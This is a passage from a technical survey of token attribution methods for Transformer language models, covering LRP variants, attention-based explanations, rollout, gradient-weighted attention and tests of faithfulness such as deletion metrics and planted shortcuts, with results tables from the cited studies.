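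In a linear model without biases, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero, and leave-one-out with the removed input set to zero. The methods' scores differ only where the network is nonlinear. LRP passes relevance through a simple activation function unchanged, but Transformers also have attention and normalisation, which rescales each token's vector. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that both break conservation of relevance because their multipliers depend on the input.

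CP-LRP, a 2022 version for Transformers, treats these multipliers as constants. It fixes the attention weights $A$ at the values they had for this review. A head's output $O = AV$ is then linear in the values $V$, and all the relevance flows through them:

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}$$

Here $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ places on token $i$, $p$ indexes the components of a value vector, and $R_{jp}$ is the relevance at the head's output. AttnLRP (2024) sends only half of this amount to the values and the other half to the attention weights. It passes the second half back through the softmax and divides it between queries and keys.

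Suppose an attention head at the token "10" draws information from the token "3". CP-LRP assigns relevance for the information that moved, and most of it goes to "3". AttnLRP also assigns relevance for the query-key match that made the head attend to "3", and part of that goes to "10". CP-LRP therefore tends to miss words that matter mainly because they affect where heads attend.

AttnLRP conserves less relevance than CP-LRP. Softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias and absorbs relevance. In tests on image Transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP. AttnLRP still located objects better on one of the models, so conserving more relevance doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

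Arras and colleagues proved that both versions can be computed as gradient times input on a rewritten network, which has the same outputs but treats chosen quantities as constants in the backward pass. This method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing AttnLRP software. It also implies that a CP-LRP score measures roughly how much a word contributed with the attention pattern held fixed.

ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method, follows the residual connections to split a decoder's logit into one contribution per attention part and one per MLP. It then traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens, multiplying matrices that record how each layer mixed the tokens. Like CP-LRP, it holds attention weights constant. Unlike LRP, it stops at the MLPs, so their contributions stay in a separate sum that belongs to no word:

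$$\text{logit} = \sum_t R_t + \sum_\ell R^{\text{MLP}}_\ell$$

If an MLP turned "3 out of 10" into evidence for "negative", ALTI-Logit would show the MLP's contribution but not which words it came from. The method also currently works only for decoders that normalise before each attention block and MLP, and adapting it to BERT would take a substantial redesign.

### One product, two explanations

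Sundararajan and colleagues argued that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, a requirement they called implementation invariance. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not, because its attributions depend on the intermediate steps of the network's computation.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's equal split has this problem too. The paper's example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 of the 24 units of relevance and the intermediate result gets the other 12, which are split equally between the 2 and the 3. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. The table also includes other methods' scores for the same product.

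| Method | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The order of multiplication is a programmer's choice and has no bearing on what the network learned. It is therefore a weak defence of LRP here to say that a faithful explanation should describe the process, and so should differ when the process differs.

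You et al. then built two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax. The classifiers shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. However, integrated gradients correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, and AttnLRP at about zero, so a method unaffected by the order of multiplication can still disagree sharply with the effects of removing inputs. Standard Transformers can't be reordered this way because they have a softmax between the two multiplications. You et al. suspect a similar problem in standard Transformers but have not demonstrated it.

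### Sentiment classifiers

You et al. also fine-tuned BERT on SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and on the longer IMDB reviews. They measured how closely each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores. They then deleted tokens from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and compared how much each order degraded the prediction. A larger difference means the ranking better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

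| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion difference, SST | Deletion difference, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, holding the attention weights fixed more than doubled the correlation. The gain came mostly from the middle and later layers, which led You and colleagues to identify AttnLRP's softmax rule as a major source of error. On IMDB, the two versions scored almost the same. Integrated gradients performed poorly throughout, and its negative score on IMDB means that deleting its lowest-ranked words did more damage than deleting its highest-ranked ones.

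The last row shows a problem with using leave-one-out as a standard. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking separated important from unimportant words less than half as well as either version of LRP. This is probably because long reviews repeat their evidence, and leave-one-out gives a word a low score when other words support the same prediction. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that LRP misdescribes the model. The deletion results are better evidence for LRP on long reviews, although they also depend on how the model handles text with missing words.

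### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues chose a task in which grammar indicates the right answer. In "The actors in the film ___", the model should score "are" above "is" because of "actors", despite the singular "film" in between. They took about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one such distracting noun, and used a parser to find the subject. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 received only the words before the verb. The models were pretrained but not fine-tuned for the task. They still predicted the right form 92% to 97% of the time, and the comparison used only those cases.

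The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. For the plain gradient, it shows the result from whichever of the two norms worked better.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
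| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Plain gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

No method was best on every model. ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama 3, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The plain gradient tied with AttnLRP on the smaller BERT but was barely better than chance on Llama, so a method's success on an encoder is a poor guide to its success on a decoder. BERT's scores are lower partly because its inputs are longer, as the random scores show.

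The signs of the scores were much less informative than their ranking. Arras and colleagues counted the subject as correct if it scored above zero, and any other token as correct if it scored zero or below. Most methods did worse than chance on this test, so a word with a positive score is not necessarily one the model needed.

The benchmark assumes that when a model picks the right verb, it does so because of the subject. The distracting nouns make this plausible but don't prove it. Errors in the expected answers can also change scores substantially. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit always treated the first subject in the sentence as the expected answer, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting this on GPT-2 small raised ALTI-Logit's score on a ranking measure from about 0.60 to 0.81.

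On BERT, AttnLRP found the subject more often than CP-LRP, but CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on sentiment. The tasks and evaluation standards differ, so neither result settles which version to use. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares both treatments of attention on Transformers for gene data, finds that neither is better in every comparison, and selects the rules separately for each architecture.

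### Newer propagation rules

Several recent methods try to recover influence that the earlier rules lose. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a form of saturation inside attention. Suppose "bored" and "nowhere" carry the same information and a head attends to both. Lowering the matching score for "bored" shifts its weight to "nowhere", so the head's output barely changes and the gradient is close to zero, even though the pair matters. The paper's method adjusts the softmax gradient, freezes normalisation and rescales gradients where they combine. The paper reports better word attributions than existing gradient methods, and tests confirm that each change helps. The method still lacks a full theoretical explanation.

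*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds relevance for word position. Llama encodes position by rotating queries and keys in every layer, and earlier rules assign no relevance to those rotations. On a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on IMDB, the new rules reduced an error measure on partly masked reviews from 7.63 with AttnLRP to 6.52. The 51% improvement that the paper highlights on the much smaller TinyLlama comes from a variant that scores position alone. The full method improved by 39%, and on a second masking test its error was slightly higher than AttnLRP's.

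The method defines these position scores as half of the relevance that reaches each token's rotated queries and keys, so they reflect the word's identity as well as its position. The method also adds up only positive contributions, which means its final scores cannot show that a word counted against the label.

LRP software usually needs new code for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) addresses this with rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. These covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models, and the software also ran on a Flan-T5 model fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. On question answering, the top-scoring token was inside the model's chosen answer 97.5% of the time for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 98.6% of the time for Flan-T5. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that the scores point to the chosen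 answer but not which other words led the model to choose it.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, send the output direction for a chosen token backwards through the network, with adjustable weights for the query, key and value routes. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B by zeroing the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens, then by zeroing all the others instead. On IMDB, the method's combined score from the two tests was 30.2, compared with 11.1 for integrated gradients, 1.7 for gradient times input, 0.1 for the plain gradient and 1.5 for random scores. Integrated gradients also beat the two simpler gradient methods on factual completion and question answering, which supports the ranking in *GrAInS*.

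The comparison omits both CP-LRP and AttnLRP. This matters because the default weights are a half for values and a quarter each for queries and keys, the same split that AttnLRP's repeated halving produces, so the large lead over gradient methods may come from ideas the method shares with AttnLRP. The zero vectors are another reason for caution, given Hase and colleagues' results with them.

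## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the word with the highest attention weight is the one that produced the label. Attention weights are a convenient candidate for an explanation because the model computes them on every forward pass and a heatmap of them over a review is easy to read.

### What one weight measures

An attention weight is the coefficient that one head in one layer applies to token $j$'s value vector when computing the weighted sum for token $i$. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single review produces 144 tables of weights. To interpret "the attention on the 3", a reader needs to know the head, the layer and the token that is attending.

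Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is token $j$'s hidden state, and $f$ applies the head's value and output matrices. A token's contribution depends on both $\alpha_{ij}$ and $f(x_j)$, but an attention heatmap shows only $\alpha_{ij}$.

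Suppose a head at the token "10" puts a weight of 0.9 on a full stop and 0.1 on the "3". Let $f$ be (0.03, 0.04) for the full stop and (3, 4) for the "3". The full stop then contributes (0.027, 0.036) and the "3" contributes (0.3, 0.4), a vector about eleven times as long. The large weight still has an indirect effect, because it leaves only 0.1 for the "3". If the head could not attend to the full stop, its output would be (3, 4), about nine times as long as before.

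The head's output is also only one of the many terms that add up to a hidden state, and the MLPs and later layers may amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused. Earlier layers also mix information between positions. By the eighth layer, the hidden state at "10" may already contain information from "3" and "bored", so a weight on that position can't be read as a weight on the word "10" alone.

### The case against attention

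The first large tests used older networks. Typically, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads the text word by word in both directions, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of its hidden states, and an output layer turns that average into a label. Attention weights should explain predictions more easily here than in a Transformer, because there is very little computation between the attention layer and the output.

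Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention's agreement with gradients was 0.37, and its agreement with leave-one-out was about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, agreement with gradients was about 0.1. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

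For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. One negative review had a high weight on "waste", but a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" gave the same output, 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights moved the output by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights almost as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

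Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the weights at least rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and reran the output layer. Removing the hidden state with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases the label stayed the same. They then removed hidden states in order of importance until the label changed. For 10 of the 16 models that mixed information across words before attention, ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight needed fewer removals than ranking by the weight itself on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

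In models whose hidden states don't combine words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both papers therefore point to the same cause, which is that a heatmap assigns each weight to a single word although the weight applies to a hidden state that already combines many words.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on agreement convincing but objected to the weights that Jain and Wallace had set by hand. A trained model computes its weights with a component trained with the rest of it, so substituting arbitrary weights breaks the model being studied. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first false. An average IMDB review has 179 weights that combine into a single score, so many combinations inevitably give the same score.

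They proposed four tests of their own, also on recurrent networks. In one, they fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. On news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was unnecessary there and those datasets could not be used to test whether it explains predictions. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone. It was stable on SST film-review sentences but varied widely on records without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those records less surprising.

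Next, they gave fixed weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context and measured how well it learned the task. They compared the BiLSTM's weights with equal weights, weights the simple network learned itself, and weights from an "adversary", a model trained to copy the BiLSTM's predictions while using different attention weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
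|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights helped a network that had no other access to context, so they were not arbitrary. They marked words that are generally informative about the label, but this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words for a particular review.

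The fourth test used an adversary, a model trained to keep the original's predictions while changing its attention. On IMDB, one version matched the original's accuracy and its scores differed by an average of 0.014, while its attention diverged by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. Developers can therefore train a model to display misleading attention with almost no change in its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

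According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers cared whether attention was faithful when methods for scoring input words already existed. One answer is that attention weights are part of the model's computation, so adding back what a heatmap leaves out may repair the explanation.

### Adding back the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the weight $\alpha$ with the length of the whole contribution, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$. They applied this norm-based analysis to a pretrained BERT, without fine-tuning, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Many heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the token's contribution was small when measured by norm, because heads that gave it a large weight tended to give it a short vector (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost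 uncorrelated (−0.06).

This supports an earlier suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. The model also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

The norm corrects the error in the two-token example, but it describes only one attention step, and a long vector may point in a direction that does not affect the label.

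### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addresses mixing and residual connections. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, gives half the weight to the token's own previous state, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

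*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each entry of $R$ is a sum over paths. For example, a two-layer classifier might base its label on a special token at the start of the text. In the first layer, the start token attends only to itself, and "10" attends only to "3". In the second layer, the start token attends only to "10". The last layer's attention therefore assigns all the weight to "10", while rollout assigns 1/4 each to "10" and "3" and 1/2 to the start token.

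Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer Transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token. In the last layer, the rank correlation with the effects of these replacements was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. It was 0.70 for attention flow, a variant that limits each path by its smallest attention weight, but this method takes far more computation on long texts.

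Rollout's improvement over raw attention almost disappeared when Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a DistilBERT fine-tuned for sentiment, using gradients as the standard. Raw attention scored 0.09 and rollout 0.13. Gradients are an uncertain standard, but the result gives little reason to trust rollout on such a model. Rollout ignores value vectors and MLPs, and it treats all heads as equally important. In decoders it favours the first tokens because every later token can attend to them, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this beforehand.

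### Weighting attention by gradients

Neither raw attention nor rollout refers to a label. The same heatmap would have to explain both why a review scored high for "negative" and why it scored low for "positive". Gradient-weighted attention fixes this by asking how the chosen label's logit would respond to a small change in each weight. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, give the formula behind Grad-SAM, a method from 2021, as an average over $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

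$$M_k = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} A^{\ell h} \circ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_k}{\partial A^{\ell h}}\right)$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes multiplication of matching entries. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −2 counts as zero, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 5 counts as 0.5. The gradient reflects the value vectors and everything the later layers do. It can still miss words when the classifier is saturated, and the method discards all evidence against the label.

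*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) introduces a method, often called TransAtt, that replaces the raw attention weights with scores from relevance propagation, multiplies those scores by gradients and then combines the layers as rollout does.

### Results on fine-tuned Transformers

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) compared these methods on BERT classifiers. They removed the highest-scoring words first and recorded how far the predicted label's probability fell, so a larger drop is better. They also checked whether each method ranked the words differently when explaining the other label.

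| Method | Probability drop, SST-2 | Probability drop, IMDB | Rank correlation between labels, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.386 | 0.335 | 1.00 |
| Rollout | 0.329 | 0.339 | 1.00 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.356 | 0.266 | 0.08 |
| TransAtt | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.06 |

The correlations of 1.00 follow from the definitions of the first two methods, which never use the label. Grad-SAM does use the label, but it did worse than plain attention on both datasets, so making the explanation specific to a label did not by itself improve it. Han and colleagues' own method, which combines attention with gradients and hidden states, scored 0.654 and 0.738. But their method first discards candidate explanations that do badly on a deletion test, which gives it an advantage when the evaluation is another deletion test.

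Eggen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from gradients in BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment and news topics, where methods based on attention alone were notably weaker than gradient-weighted ones. One gradient-weighted method, which used only the start token's attention, performed about as well as SHAP and needed just one forward and one backward pass. Grad-SAM instead adds up the attention of every token, so the choice of which attention weights to include may matter as much as the gradients.

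Rollout did poorly in the BERT experiments by You and colleagues, where its correlation with leave-one-out was only 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB. It beat integrated gradients on their deletion test on both datasets, so its rankings contain some information, but CP-LRP and AttnLRP did much better on both measures.

Averaging the heads may be part of the problem. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns a coefficient for each head by removing random sets of tokens from training examples and measuring the effect on the text the model generates. The resulting scores were about as reliable as those from methods that remove tokens afresh for every example, even where a plain average of the weights was quite inaccurate, and they took a fraction of the computation. Attention weights can thus help predict a token's effect once interventions have shown which heads matter.

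Without that step, an attention map can show where a head may have moved information, but not that this information decided the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from language models told not to use a particular word. At the point of decision, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. A few heads could still differ, but a heatmap of these averages would look the same whether or not the model complied.

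Low attention is equally hard to interpret. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, blocked the answer position from attending to the question in every layer. Information about the question could still reach the answer through the tokens in between, which had copied it in early layers. The experiment therefore measures the effect of direct attention to the question, which may be much less than the question's total influence on the answer.

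## How can we tell whether a token attribution is faithful?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show four explanations of one prediction by a BERT sentiment classifier in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* The gradient's L2 norm gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME both give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to a label would find support in one explanation but not in another.

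We can't check a token attribution against a list of correct scores, because the importance of each word is what the method is meant to discover. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They usually delete words and observe how the output changes, but less often they train a classifier whose reason for its predictions they already know.

### Deleting the highlighted words

If the highlighted words drove a prediction, deleting them should change it, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into scores in 2020, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the formulas. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-scoring words:

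$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency. Suppose an explanation highlights only the "3" in our film review. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the whole review, 0.60 without the "3" and 0.85 for the "3" alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop from 0.95 to 0.60, which is 0.35, and sufficiency is the drop from 0.95 to 0.85, which is 0.10.

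An explanation can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse, depending on how the model combines words. If either "bored" or "nowhere" is enough for a negative label, an explanation that highlights only "bored" has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, because removing "bored" leaves "nowhere" in the text. If the model needs both words, the same explanation has perfect comprehensiveness but fails on sufficiency, because "bored" alone doesn't produce the label.

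Both scores also depend on how many words count as highlighted, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. To compare models that differ in confidence, Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, normalise the scores by dividing each drop in probability by the drop from setting every token's vector to zero. If zeroing every vector lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.45, the full drop is 0.50. Normalised comprehensiveness is then 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Normalised sufficiency subtracts the ratio from 1, giving 1 − 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.80, so higher is better.

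Like masking, deletion produces text unlike the training data, so the scores mix the effect of the odd text with the effect of the missing information. A classifier might rely only on the "3" but behave erratically on sentences without verbs. An explanation that highlights "looks" and "goes" could then earn high comprehensiveness, although the verbs contributed nothing to the prediction on the intact review. Sufficiency can fail in the opposite way. In Feng and colleagues' example, where the question is cut down to "did", that one word would get a perfect sufficiency score.

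Zhao and Aletras tested the scores using diagnosticity, a measure that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Diagnosticity is the share of cases in which a real explanation scores better than a random one for the same text. Zhao and Aletras used five attribution methods on four tasks, with BERT or a closely related model as the classifier. The real explanation scored better in only 39% of cases on normalised comprehensiveness and 35% on normalised sufficiency.

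These figures look worse than chance, but ties and poor explanations could have lowered them. Both scores treat a rise in probability as no change, which can produce ties, and a tie counts as a failure. The measure also assumes that real explanations are better than random ones, which may be false for some of the five methods. Low diagnosticity therefore doesn't show whether the problem lies in the scores or in the explanations.

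### Masking in proportion to the score

Ordinary deletion also ignores how the scores differ among the highlighted words. Two methods that highlight "like" and "movie" get the same result even if one scores "like" far higher than "movie" and the other does the reverse.

Zhao and Aletras proposed softer tests that use every token's score. The sufficiency test keeps each number in a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with a probability of one minus the score. If "3" scores 0.9, the first test keeps about 691 of its 768 numbers and the second keeps about 77. Diagnosticity rose to 53% for comprehensiveness and 46% for sufficiency. The ranking of methods also changed. Soft comprehensiveness sets DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, apart from random scores more often than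 it does the other four methods. Under ordinary comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT ranked second to last.

A later version for decoders zeroes whole token vectors at random and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in this test in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The sufficiency test uses each token's attribution score as the probability of keeping that token, so the sum of the scores is the average number of tokens kept. A method can therefore improve its result by giving every token a higher score. Huang and Chan measured this effect by explaining Llama 3.1 8B's predictions on IMDB reviews.

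| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat all six established methods because they left far more of the review in place. Value zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking one token's representation at a time, came last and kept the fewest words. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with gradients. Its lead in this table is suspect because it may also come from leaving more of the review in place.

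Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The original test keeps 1.26 words on average for the first method and 1.8 for the second. With a target of 0.6, the correction takes the square root of each score in the first set. This produces the second set, so the two methods now get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

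They applied the corrected test to instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models on five datasets, prompting the models with instructions rather than fine-tuning them for each task. Random scores now came last on average for sufficiency, as they should. But for comprehensiveness, random scores still beat at least two real methods on average on each model. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, random scores ranked first on one model and second on the other.

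The attribution methods beat random scores mainly when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

Even the corrected comprehensiveness score can be hard to interpret. It divides the change in output from removing part of the text by the change from zeroing the whole input. A value above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than removing all of it, so it cannot be the share of the evidence that an explanation found. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, one model averaged 1.89 with random attribution scores and between 1.56 and 2.40 with real ones. Some of these values may come from passages where zeroing the whole input barely changed the output, which would make the divisor tiny.

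Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models after the correction. But Huang and Chan used the same scores to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model, which favours Grad-ELLM. They also ran two older tests, which delete or insert words in order of importance and count how often the label flips. Four different methods came first across the two tests and two models: value zeroing, DeepLIFT, attention and the plain gradient. A claim that one method is "the most faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

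It matters less that masked text is unusual if the model has learned to handle it, as Hase and colleagues' retrained classifiers have. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* goes further by masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in each pretraining text.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues avoided the problem of missing ground truth by giving a classifier a reason they had chosen themselves. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1", and added them to the model's vocabulary. They then sampled texts from the dataset, inserted the new tokens at random positions and set each label by a fixed rule, whatever the text said. Adding these examples made the training data 20% larger. They used three rules:

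- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if another special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself and the order matters. For these rules, the team also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so the model could not treat every text with a special token as a separate kind of input.

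Before testing any explanations, Bastings and colleagues checked that the model had learned the rule by building test sets in which every text contained the shortcut. Across three datasets and three rules, the BERT classifiers averaged 99.9% accuracy on these sets, and none scored below 99.7%. A BERT trained on the unmodified data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by an average of 0.6 points or less, so the classifiers had learned the normal task as well as the rule.

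A faithful method should now rank the shortcut tokens highest. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that are shortcut tokens, counting the top one or two depending on the rule. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and rule, for BERT and an LSTM (an older recurrent network).

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
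| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, from mask tokens (BERT) or unknown-word tokens (LSTM) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest method, the L2 norm of the gradient, performed best on BERT. It scored at least 0.96 everywhere except on long IMDB reviews with the token-in-context rule. Bastings and colleagues recommend it to anyone who suspects that a BERT classifier relies on a simple combination of tokens. A developer looking for a shortcut doesn't need negative scores, though some researchers had dismissed the method because it never produces them.

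On the LSTM, the same method was among the worst. With two-token rules, it usually scored about 0.5, the result of finding one token of each pair and missing the other. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM but scored only 0.35 on IMDB when the shortcut required two tokens. A method that finds single-token shortcuts may therefore still miss those that combine tokens, such as a written rating.

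Small implementation details mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm cut the gradient method's precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative components cancel. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for another team's poor result, in which explanations found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. For integrated gradients, explaining the label's probability instead of its logit lowered the worst result from 0.47 to 0.27, while using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

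LIME benefited from more samples, and in several settings it did better when unknown-word tokens rather than mask tokens replaced the removed words. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning includes unknown-word tokens but no mask tokens, the same gap that Hase and colleagues pointed out.

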